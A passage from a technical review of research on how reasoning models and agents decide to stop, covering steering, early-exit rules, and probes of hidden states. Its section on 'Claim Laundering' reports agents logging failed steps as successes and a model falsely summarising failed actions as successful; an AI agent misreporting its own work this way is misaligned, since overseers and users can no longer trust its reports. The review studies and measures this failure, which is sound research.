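s = average of (h_end − h_step), new h = h + αs

A positive α shortens the reasoning by moving the model towards its ending, and a negative α lengthens it. The length changed fairly steadily with α up to a strength of about 0.8 in either direction, and accuracy changed by only about one percentage point up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model began repeating the same steps. An α of 1 would move an average step state all the way to the average ending state, so steering works cleanly only at strengths well below what would put the model at its ending.

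The researchers also tried prolonging the reasoning, but only when the classifier predicted a wrong answer, which it did for 12.3% of questions. Steering away from the ending then raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.76 points, or about ten questions out of 1,319. Inserting another "Step" label corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers the classifier had flagged, but made 14 right answers wrong. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" into every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. Inserting it only into flagged solutions still left accuracy slightly lower than with no intervention. The paper's reported gain of up to 35.4 points compares inserting a phrase selectively with inserting it into every solution.

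A different method pushed the hidden states back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever they moved too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and by a similar amount on seven-step problems. It didn't improve on problems with five steps or fewer, and it fell by three points on eight-step problems, though there were probably only about 31 of these.

### A direction that tracks progress

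In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) tried to measure how far a model is through its reasoning. They labelled each token j in a chain of N tokens with its relative position, p = j/N. They then fitted a vector θ to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state h, minimising the sum of (θ · h − p)². The data came from two distilled DeepSeek models on MATH-500 and GSM8K, with 30 problems from each dataset and five responses to each problem.

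The predictions followed the true position well enough to drive a progress bar. A small neural network did no better than the single vector, but a network that read the hidden states in sequence did. Progress at token 500 could be 25% or 100%, so the predictor must use something related to how much reasoning is left. That may be clues in the text, since chains of thought usually open by restating the problem and close with a phrase like "Final Answer". Comparison with a predictor given only the text would show how much the hidden states add.

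To speed up the reasoning, Eisenstadt and colleagues add αθ to each hidden state, which raises the predicted progress by α‖θ‖². One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. The unmodified 32-billion-parameter model found the right method, then repeatedly wrote "Wait" and still had no answer after 2,048 tokens. With α = 100, it gave the correct answer, 720, after 806 tokens. They report that the method also improves accuracy, and they take the intervention as evidence that the model uses the direction θ to regulate its reasoning.

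The experiment doesn't support that last conclusion, because of where the change is made. They edit the hidden state after all the attention layers, when almost the only computation left is the one that turns it into token scores. If w is the vector that produces a token's score, the edit changes the score from w · h to

w · h + α(w · θ)

Apart from a rescaling step, the added term is the same at every position, whatever the model has written, so the steering amounts to giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. It probably favours words that are common near the end of the reasoning, such as "So" and "Final", and discourages "Wait". This could shorten the reasoning even if the model never used an estimate of its progress.

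### Changing the length and triggering a stop

*The Termination Circuit*, the forum study of Qwen3-1.7B, found no direction that triggers a stop mid-reasoning, but directions that change the length of reasoning are apparently easy to find. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derived one from a long and a short solution to a single problem, and used it to lengthen or shorten a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* reports another that moves models between fast and slow thinking.

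Both findings can be true. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting its conclusion at the end of each sentence, so it writes 100 sentences on average. If steering raises the chance to 2%, the average falls to 50, but the model is still far more likely to continue than to conclude after each sentence. The direction would therefore fail the forum study's test, which requires stopping to be the most likely next step, even though it halves the average length of the reasoning.

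In the seating example, steering seems to have made the usual ending come sooner. The model checked its method, wrote a "Final Answer" line with the number 720, and then produced the end-of-thinking token. This is close to the forum post's recommendation to get the model to state a candidate answer sooner. Sun and colleagues' results are less informative on this point because the ending they studied is an answer marker in the text rather than the end-of-thinking token.

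Changing how long a model reasons and triggering a stop are probably different things. Steering along a length direction shortens reasoning on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will stop. It also pushes the model towards its conclusion whether or not it has solved the problem. Making the steering selective would require a reliable signal of correctness, and Kirin's attempts to improve answers by steering along correctness signals failed.

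### Three rules for early exit

Early exit doesn't require finding a steering direction. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) lists four kinds of early-exit rule: confidence thresholds, monitors of entropy (how spread out the next-token probabilities are), checks on whether the answer is stable, and learned stoppers. The probe-based exits from Zhang and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues are learned stoppers. The three rules below need no training.

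*ThinkBrake* measures the gap between the end-of-thinking token and the most likely alternative as a ratio of probabilities. At the end of each sentence, it stops the reasoning if

log(p_top / p_end) ≤ τ

With the usual τ of 0.1, the end-of-thinking token's probability has to be within about 10% of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 0.40, the rule stops the model when the end-of-thinking token is at 0.37 but not when it is at 0.30. The rule is equivalent to adding a small constant to the end-of-thinking token's score, so it resembles Eisenstadt and colleagues' steering, but with a bonus for only one token.

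The logarithm matters because it makes the rule depend on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than their difference. When the next token is uncertain, even the most likely one might have a probability of only 0.03, with the end-of-thinking token at 0.001. The difference is tiny even though the top token is 30 times as likely. A version of the rule that used the difference stopped models in the middle of uncertain reasoning, and its accuracy on AIME was 30% to 35%, compared with 62% to 67% for the ratio.

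DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, asks for a trial answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software replaces it with a prompt for the final answer and averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each of the answer's n positions:

C = (1/n) Σ max p

Three answer tokens with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 average to C = 0.96. If C is above a threshold, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue reasoning from where it left off. Averaging can hide a doubtful token among easy ones. With nine tokens at 0.99 and one crucial digit at 0.50, C is still 0.94.

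*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, and that DEER therefore also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. On MATH-500, that requirement alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone. This fits the forum study's results, and it means the rule can also miss wrong answers that match the earlier working.

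The third rule stops when successive trial answers agree. If Aₜ is the answer that the model gives when forced to stop at point t, the condition is

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ = … = Aₜ₋ₖ₊₁

for some fixed number k. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, collect a trial answer after every sentence. A similar method, Dynasor-CoT, does so at fixed intervals.

### Savings and accuracy costs

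In the first DEER paper, Yang and colleagues reported that reasoning was 31% to 43% shorter on average and accuracy 1.7 to 5.7 points higher for distilled Qwen models of four sizes. The conference version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, with reasoning 19% to 80% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

Some of the original gain may reflect weak baselines. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, the smallest model scored 5.6% with full reasoning. Many of its runs must have ended without a usable answer, perhaps because they reached a length limit. In such cases, a rule that forces an answer can raise accuracy even if it doesn't choose a good moment to stop.

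*ThinkBrake* compares the rules on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The averages cover six collections of mathematics and science questions.

| Rule | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 95.3% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 83.7% | – |
| ThinkBrake | 96.6% | 67.2% | 62.8% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| DEER | 94.4% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 21.8% |
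| Dynasor-CoT | 87.2% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 76.0% | 23.0% |

All three rules lose 10 to 23 points on AIME. The AIME figures for DEER and Dynasor-CoT look like single runs of 30 questions, so the ranking among the rules is uncertain, but the loss is consistent. ThinkBrake does not reduce the average accuracy of larger Qwen3 models, although it also shortens their reasoning less. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 81.7% to 82.0% accuracy with 15.8% fewer reasoning tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model went from 82.4% to 82.6% with 8.2% fewer.

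*SyncThink* reports a much larger reduction, from 2,141 tokens to 656, with average accuracy of 62.0% compared with 61.2% for full reasoning. The method stops the model when the end-of-thinking token's rank among possible next tokens is at most t · exp(−0.8H), where t is the number of tokens so far, up to a cap, and H is the entropy. If the model is nearly certain of its next token after 1,000 tokens, H is close to zero and a rank of about 1,000 is enough to stop it. *SyncThink* reports that the rank is usually between 100 and 1,000 in the middle of reasoning, so the rule works partly as a length limit. The tests included school mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science, but no competition mathematics.

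Training a model to stop sooner seems to work better than interrupting it. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose stopping points and a separate classifier to accept or reject them. Average reasoning length fell from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.2%. The classifier learned to accept a stop when the answer forced at that point matches the model's eventual answer, so by design it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. *ThinkBrake* also describes training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to prefer reasoning chains that its stopping rule had shortened. Without the rule, the trained model used 9% to 28% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 80.7%, compared with 67.2% when the rule cut off the untrained model.

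### When the model keeps reasoning anyway

DEER and Dynasor-CoT can both end a model's reasoning by inserting an end-of-thinking token. When Koh and colleagues used these rules in September 2026 to choose where to insert the token, some models later produced a second one. The researchers call this spurious termination and measured it on five sets of mathematics and science questions.

The last column of the table adds the length of the answer to the length of the reasoning.

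| Model | Rule | Runs with a second token | Accuracy, full reasoning → early exit | Reasoning tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% | 51.7% → 42.5% | 26% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Dynasor-CoT | 2.5% | 51.7% → 43.2% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% | 83.5% → 82.9% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dynasor-CoT | 2.8% | 83.5% → 73.3% | 64% | 40% |
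| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3% | 76.9% → 73.3% | 22% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Dynasor-CoT | 28.4% | 76.9% → 74.0% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% | 83.1% → 83.2% | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | Dynasor-CoT | 22.8% | 83.1% → 84.2% | 57% | 25% |

DEER cuts the tokens between QwQ-32B's thinking markers by 44% without lowering accuracy, but the answers become more than three times as long, so the total falls by only 9%. For R1-Distill-14B, the total saving almost disappears. Counting only the tokens between the thinking markers can therefore greatly overstate how much early exit saves.

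The more reasoning the rule removed, the more often the model resumed it. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500 with DEER, second tokens were rare when the exit removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of runs when it removed over nine tenths. The text before the second token also tended to be longer when more reasoning tokens were removed (correlation 0.67). On AIME, the median affected run had 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second token, and 463 tokens and no "Wait" after it.

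Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens attend too little to the inserted one. They tested this by adding a constant α to the attention score each later token gives it, in every layer and head. This multiplies the inserted token's weight by e^α before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. With α = 4, a token that would have received 0.1% of the attention gets about 5%.

On R1-Distill-14B with DEER, raising the attention to the inserted end-of-thinking token reduced the share of runs with a second such token from 16.3% to 3.8% and cut the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Lowering the attention tended to make answers longer. Raising the attention to other tokens did not help, and raising it for the token just before the inserted one made the results worse. The effect was weaker in QwQ-32B, where the share of runs with a second end-of-thinking token fell only from 33.9%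 to 28.0%. That model produces another end-of-thinking token in 60% of runs even when the software skips its reasoning, so Koh and colleagues think it has partly learned this as a habit.

In a simpler fix that worked even better for R1-Distill-14B, the software inserted a phrase announcing the answer just before the end-of-thinking token. The model then almost never produced a second end-of-thinking token (0.1%), and its average answer shrank to 444 tokens. This agrees with the forum study, since DEER typically cuts the model off before it has stated an answer. Simply forbidding the second token made answers longer and lowered accuracy.

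### Whether the continued reasoning was needed

Raising the attention improved R1-Distill-14B's average accuracy with DEER from 73.3% to 75.1%, but the runs that had shown spurious termination got worse. The table compares accuracy before and after the change.

| Questions | Affected runs | Their accuracy | Other runs | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% → 93.7% |
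| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% → 52.2% |
| AMC | 9 | 100% → 100% | 31 | 80.6% → 83.9% |
| AIME | 8 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 22 | 50.0% → 54.5% |

In all, right answers in the affected runs fell from 155 to 135 out of 178. The other runs gained about 46, which more than made up for the loss.

Some of these runs seem to have needed the continued reasoning. General damage from the intervention is an unlikely explanation, because the other runs improved. Koh and colleagues similarly conclude that the exit had removed reasoning the answer depended on, and that the model was partly making up for it. But most of the affected runs still reached the right answer with much shorter text, so much of the continuation was unnecessary. The affected runs might also be more sensitive to any disturbance. Letting the same runs finish their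 original reasoning before raising the attention would show whether the missing reasoning was the cause.

Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of compensation in *Stop Spinning Wheels*. When they cut the reasoning very short, the answers were brief and often wrong. With somewhat more reasoning, the model wrote a longer answer to make up for the missing steps, and accuracy rose, though unreliably. Once the reasoning passed a certain length, the answers became short again and accuracy levelled off.

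Software that reads the output has to allow for such continuations. Koh and colleagues took the last boxed answer in each response, but a program that took the first one after the inserted token could return an answer that the model later corrects.

### Stopping too soon

An exit is premature if the model stops with a wrong answer but would have reached the right one by continuing. Changes in accuracy don't measure this directly, because an exit can also keep a right answer that the model would have changed to a wrong one. Suppose full reasoning solves 80 problems out of 100, and an exit rule makes six of those answers wrong but gets six other problems right. Accuracy is still 80%, although six exits were premature. A fall in accuracy is therefore a lower bound on how often a rule stops too soon.

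By this measure, the agreement rule can perform very badly on hard problems. Liu and Wang tested it on a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4% and the model used 37% fewer tokens. But accuracy fell from 91.0% to 55.0% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2024. At least 36% of the MATH-500 exits and 60% of the AIME exits were premature.

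A likely reason is that the model's guesses after neighbouring sentences are not independent. If a few sentences only set up notation, the model will make the same guess after each of them. The matching guesses can then look like a settled answer when nothing relevant has happened. On MATH-500, most of this model's answers kept changing until late, and they most often settled around 80% of the way through the reasoning. Liu and Wang also trained a small network on the hidden states to predict when the answer had settled. Using it to stop early kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 90.0% but saved only 17% of the tokens.

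*ThinkBrake* disputes that its method loses accuracy on AIME because it stops too early. The paper compares the method with an oracle that tries to end the reasoning after every sentence and picks the best stopping point in hindsight. The method used more tokens on average (12,830 against 11,261 on AIME 2024), so the paper concludes that it gave the model enough time. But a method can stop some runs far too early and still have a high average if it stops others too late. Full reasoning was also about ten points more accurate than the method on AIME 2024, so the model would have got many of these problems right if it had continued.

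A model can also keep reasoning but abandon a promising line for something else. The same oracle gives a rough measure of how often this happens. On AIME, 61% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's failed runs contained at least one point at which forcing the model to answer would have produced the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so random guessing can explain few of these cases. But the right number can also come up as one guess among several, before the model has any reason to prefer it, so 61% probably overestimates how often the model abandons a promising line. In the paper's example, the model correctly finds that a puzzle has exactly four possible values, then decides to check 14 ways of placing the brackets and answers 14.

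## What agents encode about their own progress

When a reasoning model solves a maths problem, all of its work is in the text. An agent's work is in files, web pages or rooms, which the model learns about only from the observations the harness feeds back. To stop at the right time, the agent must track whether its edits and clicks have worked. Researchers have found information about this in agents' hidden states, but in many cases it has little effect on what the agent does next.

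### Whether the current code works

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs of a simple coding agent. They ran it with two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of problems from real software projects. After every edit, they saved the code and checked four properties:

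- Well-formedness: the code parses or compiles.
- Full correctness: it passes the benchmark's tests.
- Partial correctness: fewer tests fail than at the start.
- Regression: a test that passed at the start now fails.

Each result became the label for everything the agent wrote until its next edit. The researchers trained linear probes at five depths in each model and tested them on tasks not used in training. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, usually a middle one.

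| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Well-formedness is hard to learn on Verified because over 92% of the labels there are positive. On Pro, which covers several programming languages, the probe scores 0.73 to 0.76 at the first layer, before the model has done much processing, so the probe may mostly be detecting the programming language.

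As a baseline, Silva and colleagues trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. This shows that the probes detect a real signal, but that signal could be simpler than the state of the code. SWE-bench tasks start with code that fails some of the tests, so the label for full correctness is always negative before the first edit. In a hypothetical case where half of the tokens come before the first edit and the code is correct for half of the later ones, a probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

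The full-correctness probes may also be detecting task difficulty. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed early turns of the Verified runs for eventual success, the probes could barely distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.51). This doesn't conflict with the full-correctness result, because eventual success is a different target from the current state of the code. The full-correctness probes also kept an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, so they can't depend only on the particular projects. Comparing tokens after the first edit across different attempts at the same task would show how much these probes detect about the code itself.

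In a second experiment, which gives the paper its title, each probe predicted the label k steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting full correctness fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25 on Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. At k = 50, it was about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. Silva and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states carry information about edits up to roughly 25 steps before the agent makes them.

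But the median run has only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later. A task's difficulty doesn't change with k either, which could explain why the curve levels off above chance. Only points where an edit within the next k steps changes the label could provide evidence of foresight, and the overall AUROC mixes these with points where the label stays the same.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted whether whole runs succeeded. They studied three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Their probe averages the hidden states at the end of each action, excluding the final submission. Across nine combinations of model and task type, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. A stronger baseline, which tracks the model's confidence over the run, scored 0.58 to 0.80 and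 beat the probe in one combination. Each model attempted each task only once, so these results can't separate the quality of a run from the difficulty of its task.

### A failed step recorded as a success

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, avoid this problem by comparing situations that differ in only one detail. They studied decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed list. A decision model reads the goal, the agent's record of its actions and the latest observation. It then gives every option a probability in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, so it is faster and cheaper to run than an ordinary language model.

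An agent's record of its progress can be wrong, because agents often write it from what an action was meant to do rather than from what it did. In the paper's main example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The record lists a tap on the Wi-Fi toggle and a note that the goal has been completed, but the toggle is off on the current screen. The decision model gives "stop" a probability of 0.65, and the agent declares the task done. The paper's term for turning an agent's unchecked claim into a decision is claim laundering. Yet a probe trained on other goals and applied to the same model's hidden state at layer 20 gives a probability of 0.00 that the step worked.

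To find out which part of the input is responsible, the researchers made five versions of each situation. For the Wi-Fi task, they would look like this:

| Version | Tap in the record | Claim of success in the record | Toggle on the screen | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | no | off | 0.097 |
| Logged | yes | no | off | 0.292 |
| Logged + claim | yes | yes | off | 0.650 |
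| Done | yes | no | on | 0.307 |
| Done + claim | yes | yes | on | 0.650 |

Only the 0.650 for the logged + claim version comes from the real example. The other probabilities are estimates that start from 0.650 and assume each change has the average effect measured on phone tasks for decider-4b, one of the models.

Three comparisons then isolate the three parts of the input. If L is the logarithm of the probability of stopping, they are:

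Δ_obs = L(done) − L(logged) = log(0.307/0.292) = 0.05

Δ_log = L(logged) − L(honest) = log(0.292/0.097) = 1.10

Δ_claim = L(logged + claim) − L(logged) = log(0.650/0.292) = 0.80

An effect of 0.69 would double the probability. Adding the tap to the record triples the probability of stopping, and adding the claim more than doubles it again. Wi-Fi actually being on raises that probability by only 5%. Once the record contains the claim, the toggle's position makes no difference on average.

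### Records against observations

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built 1,235 such sets in three settings. The phone tasks use real screens from 245 Android apps, converted to text. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, a failed action returns "Nothing happens." In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the record lists clicks on the required product options, but the page still shows them unselected. The agent commits itself by stopping in the phone tasks, moving on to the next subgoal in ALFWorld, and buying in WebShop.

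The table shows how often decider-4b, decider-12b, Kev-4B and Jev committed in the logged + claim version, and the range of their average effects. Jev is a commercial model whose weights are not public.

| Setting | Committed after a claimed failure | Observation | Logged action | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 84% to 96% | +0.05 to +0.61 | +0.20 to +2.31 | +0.32 to +0.95 |
| ALFWorld | 80% to 97% | +0.28 to +1.19 | +0.25 to +4.41 | +0.32 to +1.28 |
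| WebShop | 53% to 100% | −0.09 to +0.20 | +0.31 to +3.71 | +0.07 to +0.98 |

The record had the largest effect in all 12 combinations of model and setting. The closest case was Kev-4B in ALFWorld, where the claim had an effect of 0.32 and the observation 0.28.

The measure somewhat favours the logged action over the observation. A probability can't exceed 1, so if logging the action has already raised it to 0.9, the observation can add at most 0.11 to its logarithm. The claim has no such advantage, because its effect and the observation's are both measured from the logged version. The claim still had a larger average effect than the observation in all 12 combinations, although the difference was sometimes small.

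The researchers wrote these claims from templates, so they also tested records written by a language model. They gave Qwen3.5-9B identical screens from before and after a failed step, and a standard prompt that told it to be critical. It still reported success in 78 of 200 summaries, according to an automatic check by the same model. After one of these false summaries, three decision models stopped in 77% to 94% of cases, compared with 26% to 48% after an honest summary of the same step. The researchers constructed all the failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents falsely claim completion in ordinary use.

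Training models to make decisions doesn't seem to create the bias, because the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B model underlying two of the decision models already responded more to the claim (+0.51) than to the screen (+0.02). Kev-9B, a larger model, did somewhat better. It gave more weight to the screen than to either part of the record, but still stopped after 65% of claimed failures.

### What the hidden states contain

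The researchers next trained linear probes to predict whether the last step had worked, and tested them on held-out apps, household tasks and shopping goals. The most useful test includes only situations where the record contains a claim of success, so that claim can't help the probe tell which steps worked. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own probability of committing.

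| Model | Phones: output | Phones: probe | ALFWorld: output | ALFWorld: probe | WebShop: output | WebShop: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The probe's perfect scores, on ALFWorld and WebShop, are its least informative results because failures there always leave the same kind of trace in the text, such as "Nothing happens." A simple text classifier also scores 1.00, so the probe may have detected only such phrases. These results show only that the models often committed despite obvious evidence of failure.

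On phones, success depends on both the goal and what the screen shows. The text classifier reached only 0.59 across all versions, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes, but it is a weak baseline because it counts words and word pairs on the screen and isn't given the goal. Even so, the probes' advantage over the model's own output is good evidence that the model computes something about the step's result that its decision doesn't reflect.

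ALFWorld also shows why a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions. The output of decider-4b ranked successes above failures there with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model still moved on after 90% of claimed failures because its probabilities were too high almost everywhere.

### Where the record takes effect

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching on decider-4b to see how the decision forms. At each layer, they patched the hidden state at the answer position and measured how much of the difference between two versions' decisions this reproduced. Patching before layer 16 of 32 had no effect.

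| What differs between the versions | Reproduced at layer 24 | Reproduced at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, phones | 25% | 62% |
| Claim, ALFWorld | 21% | 46% |
| Logged clicks, WebShop | 12% | 61% |

Layer 24 already reproduced 60% of the observation's effect in the phone setting and 72% in ALFWorld. In the larger decider-12b, the observation's effect also appeared first in all three settings, and the record's effect followed a few layers later.

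Each percentage is a share of that input's own effect, and the observation's total effect is often tiny. The results therefore show when each input reaches the answer position, but not that the late layers erase the on-screen evidence. That evidence may still be there but have too little influence on the output.

Deleting the record's tokens halfway through the network, from layer 20 onwards, didn't solve the problem either. With this change, decider-4b committed after failed steps as often as before, presumably because later tokens already contained the record's information. Deleting the record from the input altogether made the phone model reject 93% of correct completions, because it no longer had information about what it had already done.

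### A veto based on the probe

The middle layers contain the better signal, so the researchers' method, EVIGATE, uses a linear probe on one of them to estimate the probability that the last step worked. If the model chooses to stop, proceed or buy and the estimate is below a threshold, EVIGATE blocks that choice and takes the best of the other options. The hidden state is already available, so the check added at most 2% to the time per decision.

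They tested it in running agents, with decider-4b making the choices. To produce enough silent failures, they made 30% of relevant actions fail in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of first attempts at the decisive tap in a text-based phone simulator. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
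| Random vetoes at about the same rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EVIGATE, calibrated on the offline versions | – | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| EVIGATE, calibrated in the target setting | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

Calibrated in the target setting, EVIGATE raised the share of completed tasks by 18.7 points in ALFWorld, 5.1 in the phone simulator and 5.0 in WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is the least informative about the probe, because about 80% of the steps it checked there had failed. Retrying was therefore nearly always sensible, and random vetoes achieved most of the same improvement. EVIGATE's 3.0-point advantage over random vetoes in ALFWorld is within the noise. It beat them by 4.7 points in the phone simulator and 9.0 in WebShop, so its choice of which decisions to block mattered there. However, the 5.0-point gain in WebShop is only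 ten more successes in 200 tasks.

Probes calibrated on the offline versions failed on the running agent, even though the same kind of probe had been nearly perfect offline. In WebShop, the probe blocked 95% of purchases. A running agent writes a thought at every step and visits pages in other orders, so its hidden states differ from the constructed ones. A few hundred labelled examples from the agent's own runs on other tasks were enough to fix this in ALFWorld and WebShop. The labels came from the environment, which could report whether an option was selected.

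A veto also helps only if the agent then does something useful. After a blocked purchase, the WebShop agent often wandered around the site instead of selecting the missing option, and it bought something in 46 runs instead of 78.

The alternative is to train the model to base its output on the evidence. Training decider-4b on pairs of phone situations reduced wrong stops after claimed failures from 91% to 47% on unseen apps and raised the effect of the screen from +0.02 to +1.34. But the model still committed after 91% of claimed failures in ALFWorld and all of them in WebShop, so it had learned what failure looks like on a phone rather than a general rule about trusting observations. Training on enough examples from all three settings fixed the problem in ALFWorld and WebShop too, at least in offline tests.

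### Better actions that agents don't take

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap when agents choose between ordinary actions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B a navigation task on a 5 × 5 grid and a version of WebShop. On the grid, the value of a move a is minus the length of the shortest route that remains after it:

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

Here sₐ is the position after the move, g is the goal, and the distance is computed as if unexplored cells were open. In WebShop, the value of clicking a product is the average reward over 40 sampled continuations.

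On the grid, a linear probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2% of states. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of states, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%.

Since the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, it might combine the agent's position, the goal and the walls into a ranking that the model never computes. Luo and colleagues respond that the probe also ranked moves correctly where a known wall made the straight route to the goal misleading. This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely, but it doesn't show that the model computes a ranking but doesn't act on it.

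Steering along the probe's direction had little or inconsistent effect on the models' choices. The researchers then learned a different direction from pairs of matched cases. If Δv is the difference in value between two cases and Δh the difference in their hidden states, they looked for the matrix B that minimises

Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where w weights the pairs and λ keeps B small. To steer the model, they add a multiple of BΔv to the hidden state. The two directions can differ because a probe needs only the numbers that predict value most cleanly. If value also changes a noisier number, and later layers rely on that one, the probe may ignore it, while B includes it.

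The learned edit changed preferences more consistently than the probe's direction did, mostly in later layers. Random or shuffled edits of the same size did not show this pattern. Applied during whole tasks, the learned edit raised success on the grid from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Some of that gain may have come from the software, which also replaced moves into known walls with the probe's best valid move. On WebShop, where the software made no such replacements, rewards rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

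Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared changes to hidden states with changes to the text. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key and open a door in a 9 × 9 grid, reasoning before each move. Its preferred move settled about halfway through the reasoning, similar to the results for single answers. The researchers then added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the preferred move in all cases where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

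Steering the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing those states with states from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Comparing these edits with adding a sentence to the context is uneven, because every layer processes the sentence while the edits alter one layer. Still, the comparison agrees with *Claim Laundering* that a short statement in the context can greatly affect what an agent does, whether or not the statement is true.

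Missing information may explain part of the missing connection. Okcu and colleagues could decode the agent's exact position in 35% of held-out cases before it reasoned but only 13% afterwards, though they could usually still tell whether it had the key. Yet the agent's moves became more consistent with its estimated preferences after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position can't explain this improvement.

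Other studies also find a gap between what models encode and what they do. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models predicted whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, even for models that failed to act on this information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model gets in a game with the payoff it could have got by acting on the belief that a probe extracts. This test doesn't use steering, so a badly chosen steering direction can't explain the gap between the two payoffs.

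### Settled, but not necessarily right

An agent can also settle on one reading of a task before it has gathered the evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of this by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that an agent answers by searching for documents. At each step, they took the hidden state of the last token and computed its average similarity across the runs:

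Sim = average over pairs of runs i, j of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

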